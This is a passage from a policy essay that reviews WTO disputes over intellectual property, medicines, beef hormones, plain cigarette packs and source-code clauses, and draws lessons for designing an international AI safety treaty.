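Both governments claimed victory. China called the report a "broad affirmation" of its system, while USTR's *World Trade Organization Adopts Panel Report in China* (2009) stressed the breaches. The decision on the thresholds is also open to two readings.

One reading is that the panel showed proper respect for national systems. No country can prosecute every seller of fakes, and Saggi and Trachtman think some kind of threshold is unavoidable. The panel judged China's thresholds by conditions in China, and it refused to use the stricter terms of American free trade agreements to interpret Article 61. Peter Yu, a specialist in intellectual property law, told a meeting in 2009 that both decisions benefited developing countries. If the panel had ruled that a threshold of 500 copies was too high without any data on the market, it would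 have been guessing at what China's criminal law should be.

The other reading is that the minimum standard existed but nobody could enforce it. If the normal size of a business varies by product, a single threshold for all products will almost certainly be too high for some. Saggi and Trachtman observe that ¥50,000 of sales might be enormous in one market and trivial in another. China was therefore probably in breach for at least a few products, yet it kept its thresholds. No government has brought a second case with better evidence, perhaps because it would have to pay for a market study of each product and might win a change for that product alone.

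The first reading is more convincing as an account of the law, since the panel rejected China's broad claims to discretion and did not rule out a better-prepared complaint. The second describes the practical result more accurately. A treaty with an open term can still be enforced, but each attempt can be expensive for the complainant.

It could be much harder to prove that a national rule is too weak under an AI treaty. Suppose the treaty required developers to report "serious" incidents, and one country's law counted only those that caused more than $10 million of damage. Another government would have to show that serious incidents were causing less damage than that. Shops sell DVDs in public, but the records of an AI failure usually belong to the developer and perhaps its regulator. The same difficulty would arise with computing thresholds, and it has already arisen in labour complaints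 under trade agreements.

Drafters could write the numerical threshold into the treaty, although it might soon be out of date. They could also require any government that sets its own threshold to publish the data behind it and show that the threshold catches what the treaty covers. This would put the burden of proof on the government, which has the evidence. Governments that value their leeway would probably resist such a clause, but without it a complainant might lose even when its suspicion was correct.

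### Back to tariffs

Before China joined the WTO in 2001, the United States tried to make it improve its intellectual property protection by threatening it. *The TRIPS Enforcement Dispute*, Yu's study of the case, lists threats of trade sanctions, loss of normal tariff treatment and opposition to China's WTO membership. In 2007, the United States instead filed a complaint under the WTO's procedures.

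In 2018 the United States went back to Section 301. Its investigation covered the theft of trade secrets by hacking and pressure on foreign companies to hand over technology, so the later tariffs were not simply a response to losing on piracy. Global Trade reports that the US government argued WTO rules did not cover most of these practices. The United States imposed extra tariffs on Chinese goods and told a WTO panel that China had retaliated against about $110 billion of American goods.

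China challenged the tariffs, and a WTO panel ruled in its favor in *United States – Tariff Measures on Certain Goods from China* (2020). The tariffs discriminated against China and exceeded the maximum rates that the United States had promised. The United States argued that the two governments had already settled the matter, but the panel did not accept this. The United States also argued that it needed the tariffs to protect public morals. According to *WTO Panel Rules Against U.S. Claim that Tariffs on Chinese Goods*, the panel gave countries considerable freedom to define public morals but found that the United States had not proved the tariffs necessary. The United States had again lost for lack of proof, this time as a defendant relying on an exception. It appealed in October 2020 to the WTO's appeals court, which was idle, so the ruling never took effect.

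By then the two governments had made their own deal, the "Phase One" agreement, signed in January 2020. China promised to buy $200 billion more in American goods and services over two years, and the United States halved its tariffs on $120 billion of Chinese goods. In *US-China Phase One Deal*, an article on the blog Regulating for Globalization, Zhou and Gao (2020) count 36 provisions in the intellectual property chapter, most of them aimed at China. In *U.S. and China Conclude Phase One Trade Agreement*, Price and Brightbill (2020) call the commitments in the technology transfer chapter "detailed and binding", and quote a ban on either side requiring or pressuring the other's companies to transfer technology.

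The duties are more specific than Article 61, but "pressure" is still open to interpretation, and what an official says to a company in private is harder to document than the sale of DVDs. The larger change is that no neutral panel decides disputes. CSIS's *What's Inside the U.S.-China Phase One Deal?* explains that they go to a bilateral arrangement, which USTR runs on the American side. If talks fail, the complaining government may act on its own assessment. If the other government thinks the complaining government acted in bad faith, its remedy is to leave the agreement.

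The United States therefore no longer has to convince an outside judge that China is doing too little. But American Action Forum's *The Details of Trump's Phase One Trade Deal with China* describes American power to enforce the deal as unsatisfactory. A smaller country would gain even less from this arrangement, because it could declare a breach just as freely but would have little trade to withhold.

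## Access to medicines: flexibilities on paper and in use

In the Indian, American and Chinese cases, one government accused another of taking more freedom than TRIPS allowed. Disputes over medicines have mostly concerned freedom that the treaty explicitly grants. A country may override a drug patent, and poor countries had an urgent reason to do so in the late 1990s, when effective HIV drugs existed but almost none of their patients could afford them. Governments have since used this and other flexibilities more often than many accounts suggest. They have had the most trouble when a valuable market was at stake, or when they needed another country's factories to make the drugs.

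### Overriding a patent

If a company charges more for a drug than a health ministry can pay, the ministry can use a compulsory licence to let a local factory copy it. The main conditions in Article 31 of the WTO text are:

- The applicant must first have asked the patent holder for permission on reasonable commercial terms. A government may skip this step in an emergency, or when it wants the product for public non-commercial use, such as supplying state hospitals.
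- The patent holder must receive adequate payment, and a court or another independent authority must be able to review both the licence and the amount.
- The licence cannot be exclusive, and its scope and length must match its purpose.
- The product must go mainly to the domestic market.

A country can grant a compulsory licence without an emergency, which only removes the duty to negotiate first. Rich countries have used these licences too. *Driving a decade of change* ('t Hoen, Berger and colleagues, 2011) reports that Canada granted 613 of them for medicines between 1969 and 1992 and had some of the lowest drug prices in the industrialised world. Canada stopped because the North American Free Trade Agreement required it to change its system.

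### South Africa, Brazil and the Doha Declaration

Around 2000, HIV treatment cost $10,000 to $15,000 per patient a year, and only one in a thousand Africans with HIV had access to it. South Africa had amended its Medicines Act in 1997 to make drugs cheaper, partly by allowing parallel imports, which means buying a patented drug in a country where its maker sells it for less. About forty drug companies sued in a South African court in 1998, arguing that the law violated TRIPS and the country's constitution. *Canada and access to medicines in developing countries* (Lexchin, 2013) recounts that the US government and the European Commission supported the companies.

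In early 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a three-drug combination for $350 a year, when the original manufacturers' lowest announced price was about $1,000. Public anger at the lawsuit grew, and the US government withdrew its support. The companies dropped the case in April 2001, so no court ever decided whether the law complied with TRIPS.

Brazil began granting drug patents in 1996, nine years before it had to, and at one point three patented medicines out of seventeen took up 75 per cent of its AIDS programme's drug budget. Its patent law allowed a compulsory licence when the patent holder did not manufacture the product in Brazil, and the United States filed a WTO complaint about this in 2000. Celso Amorim, then Brazil's ambassador to the WTO, recalls in Intellectual Property Watch's *Brazilian Legend Celso Amorim Recounts Negotiation For TRIPS Flexibilities* that Brazil responded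 by requesting consultations on similar rules in American law. "They gave up," he says of the Americans, though he is not sure which of their reasons mattered most.

Under the settlement described in USTR's *United States and Brazil agree to use newly created Consultative Mechanism* (2001), Brazil kept its law but promised to warn the United States before using the disputed provision, and the United States reserved its right to return to the WTO.

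In November 2001 trade ministers met in Doha, Qatar, to start a new round of talks. Lewis, who covered the meeting for SciDev.Net, reported that failure to agree on medicines had threatened the outcome of the summit. Some rich countries had also recently seen a need for compulsory licences themselves. During the anthrax scare a month earlier, Canada had threatened to override Bayer's patent on the antibiotic ciprofloxacin. Canada had opposed a strong statement on public health before Doha but supported one there, and Lexchin notes that some observers attributed the change to embarrassment.

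The WTO's *Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health* (2001) settled several points:

- Each country decides on what grounds it grants compulsory licences.
- Each country decides what counts as an emergency, and HIV, tuberculosis or malaria can qualify.
- Each country chooses its own rule on parallel imports, provided that it does not discriminate between nationalities.
- The least-developed countries need not grant or enforce drug patents until 2016, a date that WTO members later extended.

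Except for the last point, the declaration mostly confirmed what the 1994 text already allowed. It still made a practical difference, because patent holders had threatened legal action against agencies buying HIV drugs in Africa, and the agencies' suppliers wanted assurance that they would not be sued. The declaration also shows that governments can agree on what open wording means without waiting years for a panel to interpret it.

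### Exporting to countries without factories

Compulsory licences were of little use to a country with no drug industry. It could license imports, but a foreign factory working under a compulsory licence had to sell mainly to its own market. The problem was set to get worse in 2005, when India, the main source of cheap copies, had to start granting drug patents.

The ministers at Doha asked for a solution by the end of 2002. WTO members agreed on a temporary waiver in August 2003 and voted in 2005 to make it permanent as Article 31bis. It took effect in January 2017, when enough members had ratified it, and Intellectual Property Watch (2017) calls it the first amendment to any WTO agreement. The system works as follows:

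1. The importing country notifies the WTO of the drug and the quantity it needs. Unless it is a least-developed country, it must also show that it cannot make enough of the drug itself. If the drug has a patent there, the country normally confirms that it will issue its own compulsory licence.
2. The manufacturer asks the patent holder for a voluntary licence, unless an exception applies.
3. If that fails, the exporting country grants a compulsory licence for the stated quantity only, all of which must go to the countries that asked for it.
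4. The manufacturer labels or marks the product to distinguish it from the original. Before shipping, it posts the quantities and distinguishing features on a website.
5. The exporting country notifies the WTO of the licence and its conditions. The patent holder is paid once, in the exporting country, at a rate based on what the drug is worth to the importing one.
6. The importing country takes reasonable steps to prevent re-export, and other members must be able to block any diverted supplies.

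The system has produced one completed order. Canada passed an export law in 2004, and by mid-2006 its health regulator had reviewed a three-in-one HIV pill made by the Canadian company Apotex. Apotex then had to wait because Canadian law required it to name an importing country before it could seek a licence. In July 2007 Rwanda notified the WTO that it wanted 15.6 million tablets, enough to treat about 21,000 people for a year. Rwanda also said it would not enforce any patents on the drug (Hestermeyer 2007, *Canadian-made Drugs for Rwanda*).

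Canada granted the licence in September 2007, two weeks after Apotex applied. Rwanda then held a public tender, which Apotex won in May 2008. Its price was $146 per patient per year, which the Canadian HIV/AIDS Legal Network compares with $176 for the cheapest generic version publicly reported at the time. Apotex shipped about 14.4 million tablets in September 2008 and September 2009.

The Canadian government and its critics disagreed about the cause of the delay. In a 2010 statement to the WTO, published by the campaign group KEI, Canada said that its licensing procedure had taken just over two months of a three-and-a-half-year process. Kohler, Lexchin and colleagues (2010), in *Canada's Access to Medicines Regime*, counted 25 months between regulatory approval and the first shipment. They attributed 13 of these to waiting for an importer and negotiating with patent holders. Lexchin had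 worked for a law firm that represented Apotex, but most of the dates in the two accounts match. The licence itself was granted quickly, but Apotex could not prepare for it earlier because it first had to name an importer.

Apotex called the law unworkable and said it would not use it again unless Canada simplified it. One reform bill died in Canada's Senate in 2011, and the House of Commons voted down another in 2012.

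Other countries have had no more success. Intellectual Property Watch (2015) reported a WTO working paper's finding that about 80 per cent of the world's exporting markets had laws allowing such licences. Yet hardly anyone exported under those laws. *A one-time-only combination* (2013) suggests one reason is that the public notice may expose a poor country to pressure from drug companies. Importers also had easier options, such as buying from a country where the drug had no patent. Bolivia tried to obtain COVID-19 vaccines from Canada in 2021, but the vaccine was not on the list of eligible products in Canada's patent law, and Canada never granted the licence.

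Rich countries also created a difficulty for themselves in 2003, when the United States, the EU, Japan and several others opted out of the system as importers. Medicines Law & Policy's *How to use the mechanism* explains that they can still import generics that need no compulsory licence in the country of manufacture.

### The exemption for the poorest countries

The least-developed countries have a much simpler flexibility. They do not have to apply most of TRIPS until July 2034, and a separate exemption frees them from granting or enforcing drug patents until January 2033. They can use the drug exemption without notifying the WTO, negotiating with a patent holder or paying a royalty. A country loses both exemptions if it is no longer classed as least-developed.

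Some of these countries are bound by stricter regional treaties. In *The role of intellectual property rights on access to medicines*, Motari, Nikiema and colleagues (2021) examined the laws of 47 African countries. Two regional agreements that predate TRIPS, from 1977 and 1982, provide for drug patents without exempting their poorest members. Motari and colleagues conclude that 21 WTO members in the region are unlikely to benefit from the exemptions. That may be too pessimistic about what happens in practice, because a country can grant a patent and then decline to enforce it. Rwanda is party to one of the two agreements but still told the WTO that it would not enforce any patents on Apotex's pill.

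### What the counts show

In *Medicine procurement and the use of flexibilities* (2018), 't Hoen, Veraldi and colleagues tested the common, long-standing view that TRIPS flexibilities were rarely used. They collected legal notices, licences and unpublished letters from agencies that buy medicines. They counted an instance whenever a government announced it would use a flexibility, somebody applied for one, or a government used one. They also counted some purchases for which the government said no patent applied.

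One study found 176 possible uses of these flexibilities by 89 countries between 2001 and 2016. Of these, 100 were compulsory or public-use licences, and governments carried out 81 of them. In 11 of the other 19 cases, the patent holder had lowered its price, donated the drug or agreed to a voluntary licence. Most of the 176 uses concerned HIV and happened during routine purchasing, with little publicity. In 26 cases, a government told its supplier that the country had no relevant patent, which was true in only four.

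Dunn, ’t Hoen and colleagues (2026) extended the record to 2024 in *TRIPS flexibilities help change policy and practice to increase access to medicines*. They searched three medical and legal databases, screened 594 papers and checked each reported case. When documents were missing, they asked officials. Their narrower definition excludes the purchases that involved no patent measure.

| Compulsory and public-use licences, from Dunn and colleagues | 2001–2016 | 2017–2024 | Whole period |
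|---|---|---|---|
| Instances | 113 | 36 | 149 |
| Share carried out | 70% | 33% | 61% |

A quarter of the cases since 2017 were still pending, which explains part of the fall. High-income countries accounted for 15 per cent of instances in the decade to 2014 and 54 per cent in the decade after, often because patients wanted expensive drugs for cancer or rare diseases. These countries carried out a smaller share of their licences than developing countries did.

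In these counts, a licence is "carried out" once a government issues it, even if the government never buys any medicine under it. One instance may cover a single drug or every drug in the country, so the totals are a poor measure of patients treated or money saved. An abandoned licence may have been a success if the threat of it brought the price down. Correa (2018), in *Flexibilities provided by the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights*, warns that generous classification can easily overstate use. Both studies involved Ellen 't Hoen of Medicines Law & Policy, whose database supplied most of the cases and who favours wider use of flexibilities.

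A more serious gap is that nobody can count the licences that governments wanted but were afraid to request. A total of 149 might mean that countries used the treaty freely, or that they would have issued several times as many without foreign pressure.

### Pressure and stricter treaties

The United States and the European Union responded harshly to compulsory licences in Brazil, India and Thailand. In 2016 Colombia considered a compulsory licence for imatinib, the leukaemia drug that Novartis had failed to patent in India. Switzerland and the United States objected, and US officials threatened to withdraw money for Colombia's peace process. Colombia did not issue the licence, although it later issued one for the HIV drug dolutegravir.

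Governments also gave up leeway by accepting treaty duties beyond the TRIPS minimum, which lawyers call "TRIPS-plus". The free trade agreement that the United States and Jordan signed in 2000 allows compulsory licences only to correct anti-competitive conduct, for public non-commercial use or in an emergency, or when the patent holder fails to supply the market. TRIPS does not limit the grounds. Under the Jordanian clause, a private company could not obtain a licence only because a drug was too expensive. Westerhaus and Castro (2006), in *How Do Intellectual Property Law and International Trade Agreements Affect Access*, argue that agreements negotiated by the United States have made HIV medicines harder to obtain in poor countries.

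TRIPS allows such promises, but if a country gives an advantage to patent holders from one WTO member, it must generally give the same advantage to patent holders from every other member. There is no exception for new free trade agreements, so Jordan's promise to the United States benefits Swiss and Japanese companies too.

A country can also adopt TRIPS-plus rules in its own law. Brazil's 1996 patent law guaranteed every invention patent at least ten years from the date of grant. If the patent office took fifteen years to examine an application, protection lasted twenty-five years from filing instead of twenty. The South Centre (2021) reports that some patents could last over thirty years. Brazil's Supreme Court struck the rule down in May 2021. If a treaty had required the rule, the court's decision would not have released Brazil from that obligation.

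### The COVID-19 waiver

In October 2020 India and South Africa proposed waiving TRIPS rules on patents, copyright, industrial designs and trade secrets for vaccines, treatments, tests and related equipment during the pandemic. Supporters argued that compulsory licences were too slow, since each country would have to license each patent separately, and that a patent licence does not oblige a company to share its manufacturing methods. The EU, Switzerland and other opponents replied that factories were scarce and that existing flexibilities were enough. The United States announced in May 2021 that it would support a waiver for vaccines. The proposal had 64 co-sponsors by that November, but the WTO normally decides by consensus.

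In June 2022, twenty months after the proposal, members adopted a far narrower decision. It covers only patents needed for COVID-19 vaccines, only developing countries may use it, and it lasts five years. Its main concession lets a country export any share of the vaccines it makes under a compulsory licence. It also confirms that a government can act by emergency decree and need not negotiate with the patent holder first. Members gave themselves six months to decide whether to add tests and treatments, but had still not agreed in 2024.

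No government is known to have used the WTO's June 2022 decision on COVID-19 vaccine patents. Dunn and colleagues classify every licence they found up to 2024 under the ordinary rules or Article 31bis. Vaccine supplies already exceeded demand by the time the decision was adopted, which suggests that WTO members cannot rewrite their rules quickly enough to help in an emergency. Because of this timing, the lack of use does not prove that the decision was badly designed.

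### Who benefited from the leeway?

Defenders of TRIPS can argue that its flexibilities kept the treaty acceptable to poorer members. Ministers at the Doha meeting treated agreement on medicines as a condition for wider trade talks, which supports this argument. Governments that disliked the drug patent rules have asked for a declaration, an amendment and a waiver, and have not left the WTO. But their continued membership is weak evidence that they found TRIPS acceptable, because they would have lost their trade rights by leaving.

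States without power have used the flexibilities, contrary to critics' general claim that they could not. Motari and colleagues found that 39 of the 47 African countries had used at least one. Kenya's requests for licences on HIV drugs led the patent holders to make a voluntary deal with a Kenyan manufacturer. Aid donors also helped. The Global Fund, which pays for HIV treatment in poor countries, urged recipients to use the flexibilities, and the US government's AIDS programme increased the generic share of its HIV drug purchases from 15 to 89 per cent between 2005 and 2008. Most of the generics that donors bought came from India, where the drugs had no patents, so India's transition period probably did more for HIV patients than any single compulsory licence.

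The critics' case is stronger for middle-income countries that wanted cheaper cancer drugs. Those countries were valuable markets, no donor was paying, and drug companies and their home governments had more reason to object. Countries without drug factories also still depended on the laws of exporting countries, as Bolivia found.

These arguments for leeway carry over poorly to AI safety. TRIPS protects patent holders, and its flexibilities let governments limit that protection to safeguard public health. An AI safety treaty would itself protect the public, so flexibilities would weaken that protection. A government that used an emergency clause to skip testing might have good reasons, such as needing a new model to stop a cyberattack, but it would still expose people to the risk the treaty was meant to reduce. An exemption for poor countries might do little harm while no advanced developer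 worked there, but it might do a great deal of harm if one moved there to avoid the rules.

The procedural requirements that made Article 31bis nearly useless might therefore suit an AI treaty. The treaty could require a government that wanted to exempt a developer from testing to give public notice, name the model, limit its use and set an end date. Somebody would also have to check these notices, because the affected parties might not. Drug companies watch for compulsory licences because each one costs them money, but a developer excused from a safety test has no reason to complain, and the people at risk may not know about the exemption.

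## Beef hormones, plain cigarette packs and AI source code: trade rules as a ceiling

The disputes over patents, copyright and medicines concerned governments that gave right holders less protection than others wanted. Most WTO rules on regulation, however, are ceilings. Exporting countries can use them to challenge a food ban or safety test they consider too strict, but not to challenge a country for having no rule at all. A treaty setting minimum AI safety rules would have to work alongside these ceilings, since governments might comply with it by restricting the sale of foreign AI products.

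### What the two agreements require

The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (SPS, 1994) covers food safety and animal and plant health. The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (TBT) covers technical rules for all other products and the related tests and certificates.

| | SPS | TBT |
|---|---|---|
| International standards | Members base their rules on them, but may aim for more protection if they can justify it | Members use them as a basis unless they would be ineffective or inappropriate |
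| Evidence | A rule needs sufficient scientific evidence and a risk assessment behind it | Scientific and technical information is one factor in judging the risk |
| Uncertainty | A government may act provisionally while it looks for more evidence | No equivalent clause, though a government may skip advance notice in an emergency |
| Effect on trade | No more restrictive than the chosen level of protection requires | No more restrictive than necessary for a legitimate aim, such as health or national security |
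| Benefit of following an international standard | The rule is presumed to comply | The rule is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle |

Both agreements let a country choose how much risk it will accept, but they limit the means it can use and the evidence it can rely on. To show that a food rule restricts trade too much, a complainant must point to another measure that is reasonably available, gives the same protection and is significantly less restrictive. TBT involves a similar comparison. Suppose a country required foreign AI models to run on servers within its borders so that inspectors could reach them. An exporting country might suggest giving inspectors remote access instead, and its case would depend on whether remote inspection worked as well.

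Neither agreement requires members to regulate. SPS gives them "the right to take" protective measures, and the TBT duty to use international standards applies only "where technical regulations are required". A country with no food safety law would have trouble selling its food abroad, but it would not breach either agreement.

### The European ban on hormone-treated beef

In the 1970s, reports of illegal hormone use in French veal alarmed European consumers, some of whom linked it to hormonal irregularities in Italian adolescents. The European Communities began restricting growth hormones in 1981, according to the US Congressional Research Service's history *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (2017). From January 1989 they refused meat from animals treated with any of six hormones that American farmers use. About 90 per cent of cattle on American feedlots receive such hormones, which make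 them grow faster on less feed.

Health was probably not the only motive. European farmers were producing more beef than they could sell and feared cheaper imports. Mixed motives like these are the usual argument for ceilings, because without some test of the evidence, any government could call a trade barrier a health measure.

The United States responded in 1989 with 100 per cent tariffs on $93 million of European goods. In 1996 it took the case to the newly created WTO, and Canada filed its own complaint. A panel ruled against the ban in 1997. The European Communities appealed, and in *EC – Hormones* (1998) the WTO Appellate Body rejected much of the panel's reasoning but upheld its main conclusion.

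On several points the appeals judges gave strict regulators more freedom than the panel had:

- The panel had thought that a rule "based on" an international standard must match it. The judges said that a rule can be based on a standard without conforming to every part of it. They also treated a country's freedom to choose a higher level of protection as a right in itself, not an exception that it must earn.
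- A risk assessment need not show any minimum probability of harm. It may cover risk "in human societies as they actually exist", including the risk that farmers misuse a drug and inspectors fail to notice.
- A government may sometimes rely on a minority of qualified scientists, especially when the danger is life-threatening.
- The panel had thought it arbitrary to ban small hormone residues in beef while allowing higher natural levels in foods such as eggs and broccoli. The judges said that a duty to regulate natural hormones in ordinary food would be absurd.

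The European Communities lost because their evidence did not support the ban. Most of the studies of these hormones in cattle had found them safe if farmers followed good veterinary practice. Other studies showed that the hormones could cause cancer in general, but did not cover residues in meat. One of the panel's experts put the risk at between zero and one in a million, but he had not studied those residues either. The European Communities also argued that farmers might misuse the hormones. That risk was relevant, but the Communities had never properly assessed it.

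The European Communities argued that precaution supported their ban on hormone-treated beef. The WTO judges accepted that governments often act cautiously when harm could be irreversible, and that the SPS Agreement's clause on provisional measures reflects this. But they held that precaution could not replace the risk assessment the agreement requires.

Hardly any public evidence existed on the safety of one of the six hormones, melengestrol acetate (MGA). The United States and Canada declined to submit the assessments they knew of because the material was proprietary and confidential, a problem that would be familiar to an AI regulator. The European Communities therefore had no risk assessment for MGA and lost on that hormone too. A complainant could withhold the safety data and still win, because the government that imposed the ban needed an assessment to support it.

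AI products fall outside SPS, so a government that restricted a foreign model would not need a formal risk assessment to comply with WTO rules. If an exporting country made a good case against the restriction, the government would still have to defend it under TBT, perhaps without access to the developer's internal tests. It also could not rely on the SPS clause on provisional measures, which suits a technology whose risks are poorly understood.

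### Ten years of retaliation

An arbitrator gave the European Communities fifteen months to comply, until 13 May 1999, but they kept the ban. On 26 July the United States and Canada began to retaliate. The European Commission's *WT/DS48* lists the annual amounts as 116.8 million US dollars and 11.3 million Canadian dollars. The American figure was roughly a hundred times what arbitrators later said the US music exemption cost European songwriters each year.

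The European side commissioned 17 studies and in 2003 replaced the old ban with a new one. The new ban was permanent for one hormone, estradiol-17β, on the grounds that it was a carcinogen, and provisional for the other five, under the SPS clause for cases where evidence is insufficient. The United States replied that the science was neither new nor convincing and kept its retaliatory tariffs, so the Europeans brought a case against them. In October 2008 the Appellate Body allowed both the tariffs and the ban to remain and told the parties to start another proceeding to determine whether the new ban complied.

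They negotiated instead, and the EU kept its ban throughout. Under a deal signed in May 2009, the EU opened a duty-free quota, which grew to 45,000 tonnes, for beef from cattle raised without the hormones, and the United States began to lift its tariffs. By then the United States had been retaliating for almost ten years, at a total authorised value of about $1.1 billion. The quota was open to other exporters too, and American producers complained that Australia, Uruguay and Argentina were filling it. In 2016 they asked their government for new tariffs under Section 301. A further deal in 2019 reserved 35,000 tonnes of the quota for American beef, phased in over seven years, as EEAS (2019) reported. In return, according to USTR (2019), the United States agreed to end the Section 301 proceedings.

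The case helps answer whether a powerful government would comply with a more expensive ruling, which the music exemption left open. The EU did not comply, although the penalty of $116.8 million a year was still small for an economy of its size. It accepted the penalty to protect its consumers and farmers more than the WTO allowed. A poor country with the same ban might have given it up, because losing exports would hurt it more. The cost fell mainly on European exporters of the foods that the United States chose to tax, who had no say over hormones in beef.

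The ban did change how some American ranchers work. The US Department of Agriculture runs a certification programme for cattle raised without hormones, which lets farmers sell to Europe. Most of the American herd is still treated with hormones. A large market can therefore impose its standard on the goods it imports without changing what the exporting country allows at home. That might be enough for food safety, since Europeans do not eat the beef that America doesn't export. It would work less well for AI, because a dangerous model could do harm abroad even if its developer never sold it there.

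### Plain packs for cigarettes

In 2012 Australia required all cigarettes to come in packs of the same drab design, with the brand name in a standard typeface and no logos. Ukraine, Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Indonesia complained to the WTO in 2012 and 2013. They relied on both the TBT and TRIPS agreements, according to oriGIn, an association of producers of regional foods and drinks.

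The complainants' use of TRIPS shows that one treaty can contain both a floor and a ceiling. Its minimum standard for trademarks can limit a government's health policy if that policy restricts trademarks. The complainants argued that Australia had taken away the value of tobacco brands and had "unjustifiably" burdened their use, which Article 20 of TRIPS prohibits.

Ukraine dropped out before a hearing. The panels rejected the other four complaints in June 2018. Cuba and Indonesia accepted the result, but Honduras and the Dominican Republic appealed and lost in June 2020 (IPwars, *Tobacco Plain Packaging Laws Upheld by WTO Appellate Body*, 2020). The appeals judges confirmed that TRIPS gives a trademark owner the right to stop others from using the mark, but no positive right to use it. They also agreed that Australia's health reasons justified the restrictions.

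Under the TBT Agreement, the main issue was whether plain packs worked and whether a less restrictive measure would have worked as well. The ruling found that plain packaging laws "are apt to, and do in fact, contribute" to less smoking, as quoted in Tobacco Control Laws' *Australia* (2020). The complainants proposed higher tobacco taxes and a higher minimum age for buying cigarettes as alternatives, but neither qualified as a less restrictive measure that would work as well.

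A 2016 Australian government review estimated that plain packs, together with larger health warnings introduced at the same time, had cut the smoking rate by 0.55 percentage points in just under three years. That was about a quarter of the total decline, and the estimate cannot separate the effect of the packs from that of the warnings. Australia still won despite this modest effect, because a measure can make a meaningful contribution without solving the problem alone. A government could use the same argument to defend an AI safety test that catches only some dangerous models, if it had collected evidence of what the test caught.

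Australia also had to defend its law for about eight years. The McCabe Centre, an Australian institute for law and cancer, calls the outcome a comprehensive victory. A WTO complaint does not suspend a law, so Australians bought plain packs throughout. The effect on other governments is harder to assess. New Zealand's government said in 2013 that it would wait to see how the challenges to Australia's law turned out, and plain packs did not reach its shops until 2018. But Britain's rules date from May 2016, two years before the panels reported, and many countries had adopted similar ones by 2020, according to the UK Government's *UK Statement to the WTO Dispute Settlement Body* (2020).

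Nobody knows how many governments dropped their plans without announcing it. Even a weak complaint can delay a rule if a small country cannot afford the lawyers. A delay of several years would matter more for a rule on AI models than for one on cigarette packs, because the models would have been replaced several times by then.

### AI rules before the TBT Committee

Governments usually raise objections to another country's rule before starting a formal dispute. If a planned technical rule may significantly affect trade, and either departs from international standards or has none to follow, TBT requires the government to notify other members while it can still change the draft. They may then comment in writing or raise a "specific trade concern" in the TBT Committee, which includes all members. The committee cannot strike a rule down, but a government may amend its draft to avoid a later dispute.

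Members sent 3,337 notifications in 2019, according to *Trade Rules for Industry 4.0* (2021), a chapter in a book on AI and international economic law. They covered drones, self-driving vehicles, internet-connected devices and 3D printers. Some of the rules on 3D printers were meant to stop people from making weapons, not to make the machines safer. Many AI safety rules also concern misuse of a product that works as designed.

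The EU notified its draft AI Act in November 2021, almost three years before the law entered into force. Other governments have notified AI measures too. In *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, da Fonseca Azevedo (2024) describes continuing discussion of AI and other digital rules in the committee. She sees several difficulties in applying TBT to AI: governments define AI differently, standards bodies have produced competing standards, and a model may change after a regulator has approved it.

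TBT also may not cover all AI systems, since it applies to products. A robot or a medical scanner with AI inside is clearly a product, but a model that customers reach over the internet looks more like a service, which a different WTO agreement covers. Governments have notified AI rules under TBT, which suggests they think it applies to at least part of those rules, but a notification does not settle the legal question.

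If TBT does apply, an exporting country could argue, for example, that an AI rule requires stricter tests than regulators need for adequate confidence, or that its own laboratories have already run equivalent ones. Members must accept foreign test results "whenever possible", if they are satisfied with the foreign procedures. This duty could help an AI treaty, because developers would not have to repeat the same safety test in every country. It could also pressure a careful regulator to accept results from a careless one, although the careful regulator may refuse them if it has good reason to doubt them.

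### Can a regulator demand source code?

Some newer trade agreements limit AI regulation more directly. Under Article 19.16 of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since July 2020, no party may require a company from another party to hand over its source code, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. Source code is the human-readable instructions that make up a program, and the agreement describes an algorithm as a defined sequence of steps for solving a problem or obtaining a result.

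The clause was written partly to stop governments from passing trade secrets to local competitors. *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, lists the clause among the agreement's most important commitments and describes it as a protection against forced disclosure.

An exception lets a regulatory body or court require a company to preserve its code or algorithm and make it available "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". The body or court must protect the material against unauthorised disclosure, and the company keeps any trade secret status it claims. Another chapter of the agreement allows measures necessary to protect human life or health.

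If Canada suspected that an American model had helped someone attack a power grid, its regulator could demand the relevant code for an investigation. If Canada instead required every foreign developer to deposit its code before selling a model, a developer's government could argue that this was a general condition of sale, not a "specific" examination. Canada might reply that it examined each model separately. No panel has interpreted the exception on this point, so requiring routine access before release would be legally risky.

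Many safety tests would not raise the problem, because an evaluator can often give a model tasks and observe what it does without reading any code. Some tests need the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. It is unclear whether weights count as source code or as an algorithm expressed in source code, since no programmer writes them. The clause also covers only companies from other parties to the treaty, so it does not stop the United States from inspecting the code of its own developers.

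The exceptions differ between agreements. The source-code rule in the CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries and Britain, covers only mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. It lets governments require changes to code so that it complies with their laws, but has no express exception for regulators who need to inspect code. An AI treaty that required code inspections could therefore put a country in breach of one trade agreement but not another.

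Governments have become less certain that they want such clauses. The United States withdrew its support for one in the WTO's talks on electronic commerce in October 2023, and the text that dozens of members settled on in July 2024 left source code out. The North American rule remains in force, but on 1 July 2026 the United States declined to extend USMCA for another sixteen years, as White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026) explains. The three governments will review the agreement every year, and it will expire in July 2036 unless they agree to extend it. The *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026) from ICPA, an association of trade compliance professionals, listed the digital rules as unchanged in October 2026, with negotiations continuing.

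Strict regulators can face trade pressure even without such clauses. The US government publishes an annual list of foreign trade barriers, and St. Louis (2026), in *Trump's Updated "Special Book"*, criticises the 2026 edition for attacking other countries' digital, climate and health policies. St. Louis, who works for Public Citizen, a campaign group that opposes many of these trade demands, writes that the government has used tariff threats to obtain agreements targeting the listed policies. A country may drop an AI rule under such pressure even if a panel would have upheld it.

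### Could international standards raise weak rules?

Peter Cihon, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, took a more hopeful view of trade law in *Standards for AI Governance* (2019). He argued that researchers concerned about AI safety should help write international standards, because these can spread without a new treaty. Companies adopt them to sell in several markets. Under TBT, governments must also normally use international standards as a basis for their regulations, and can face a complaint if they do not.

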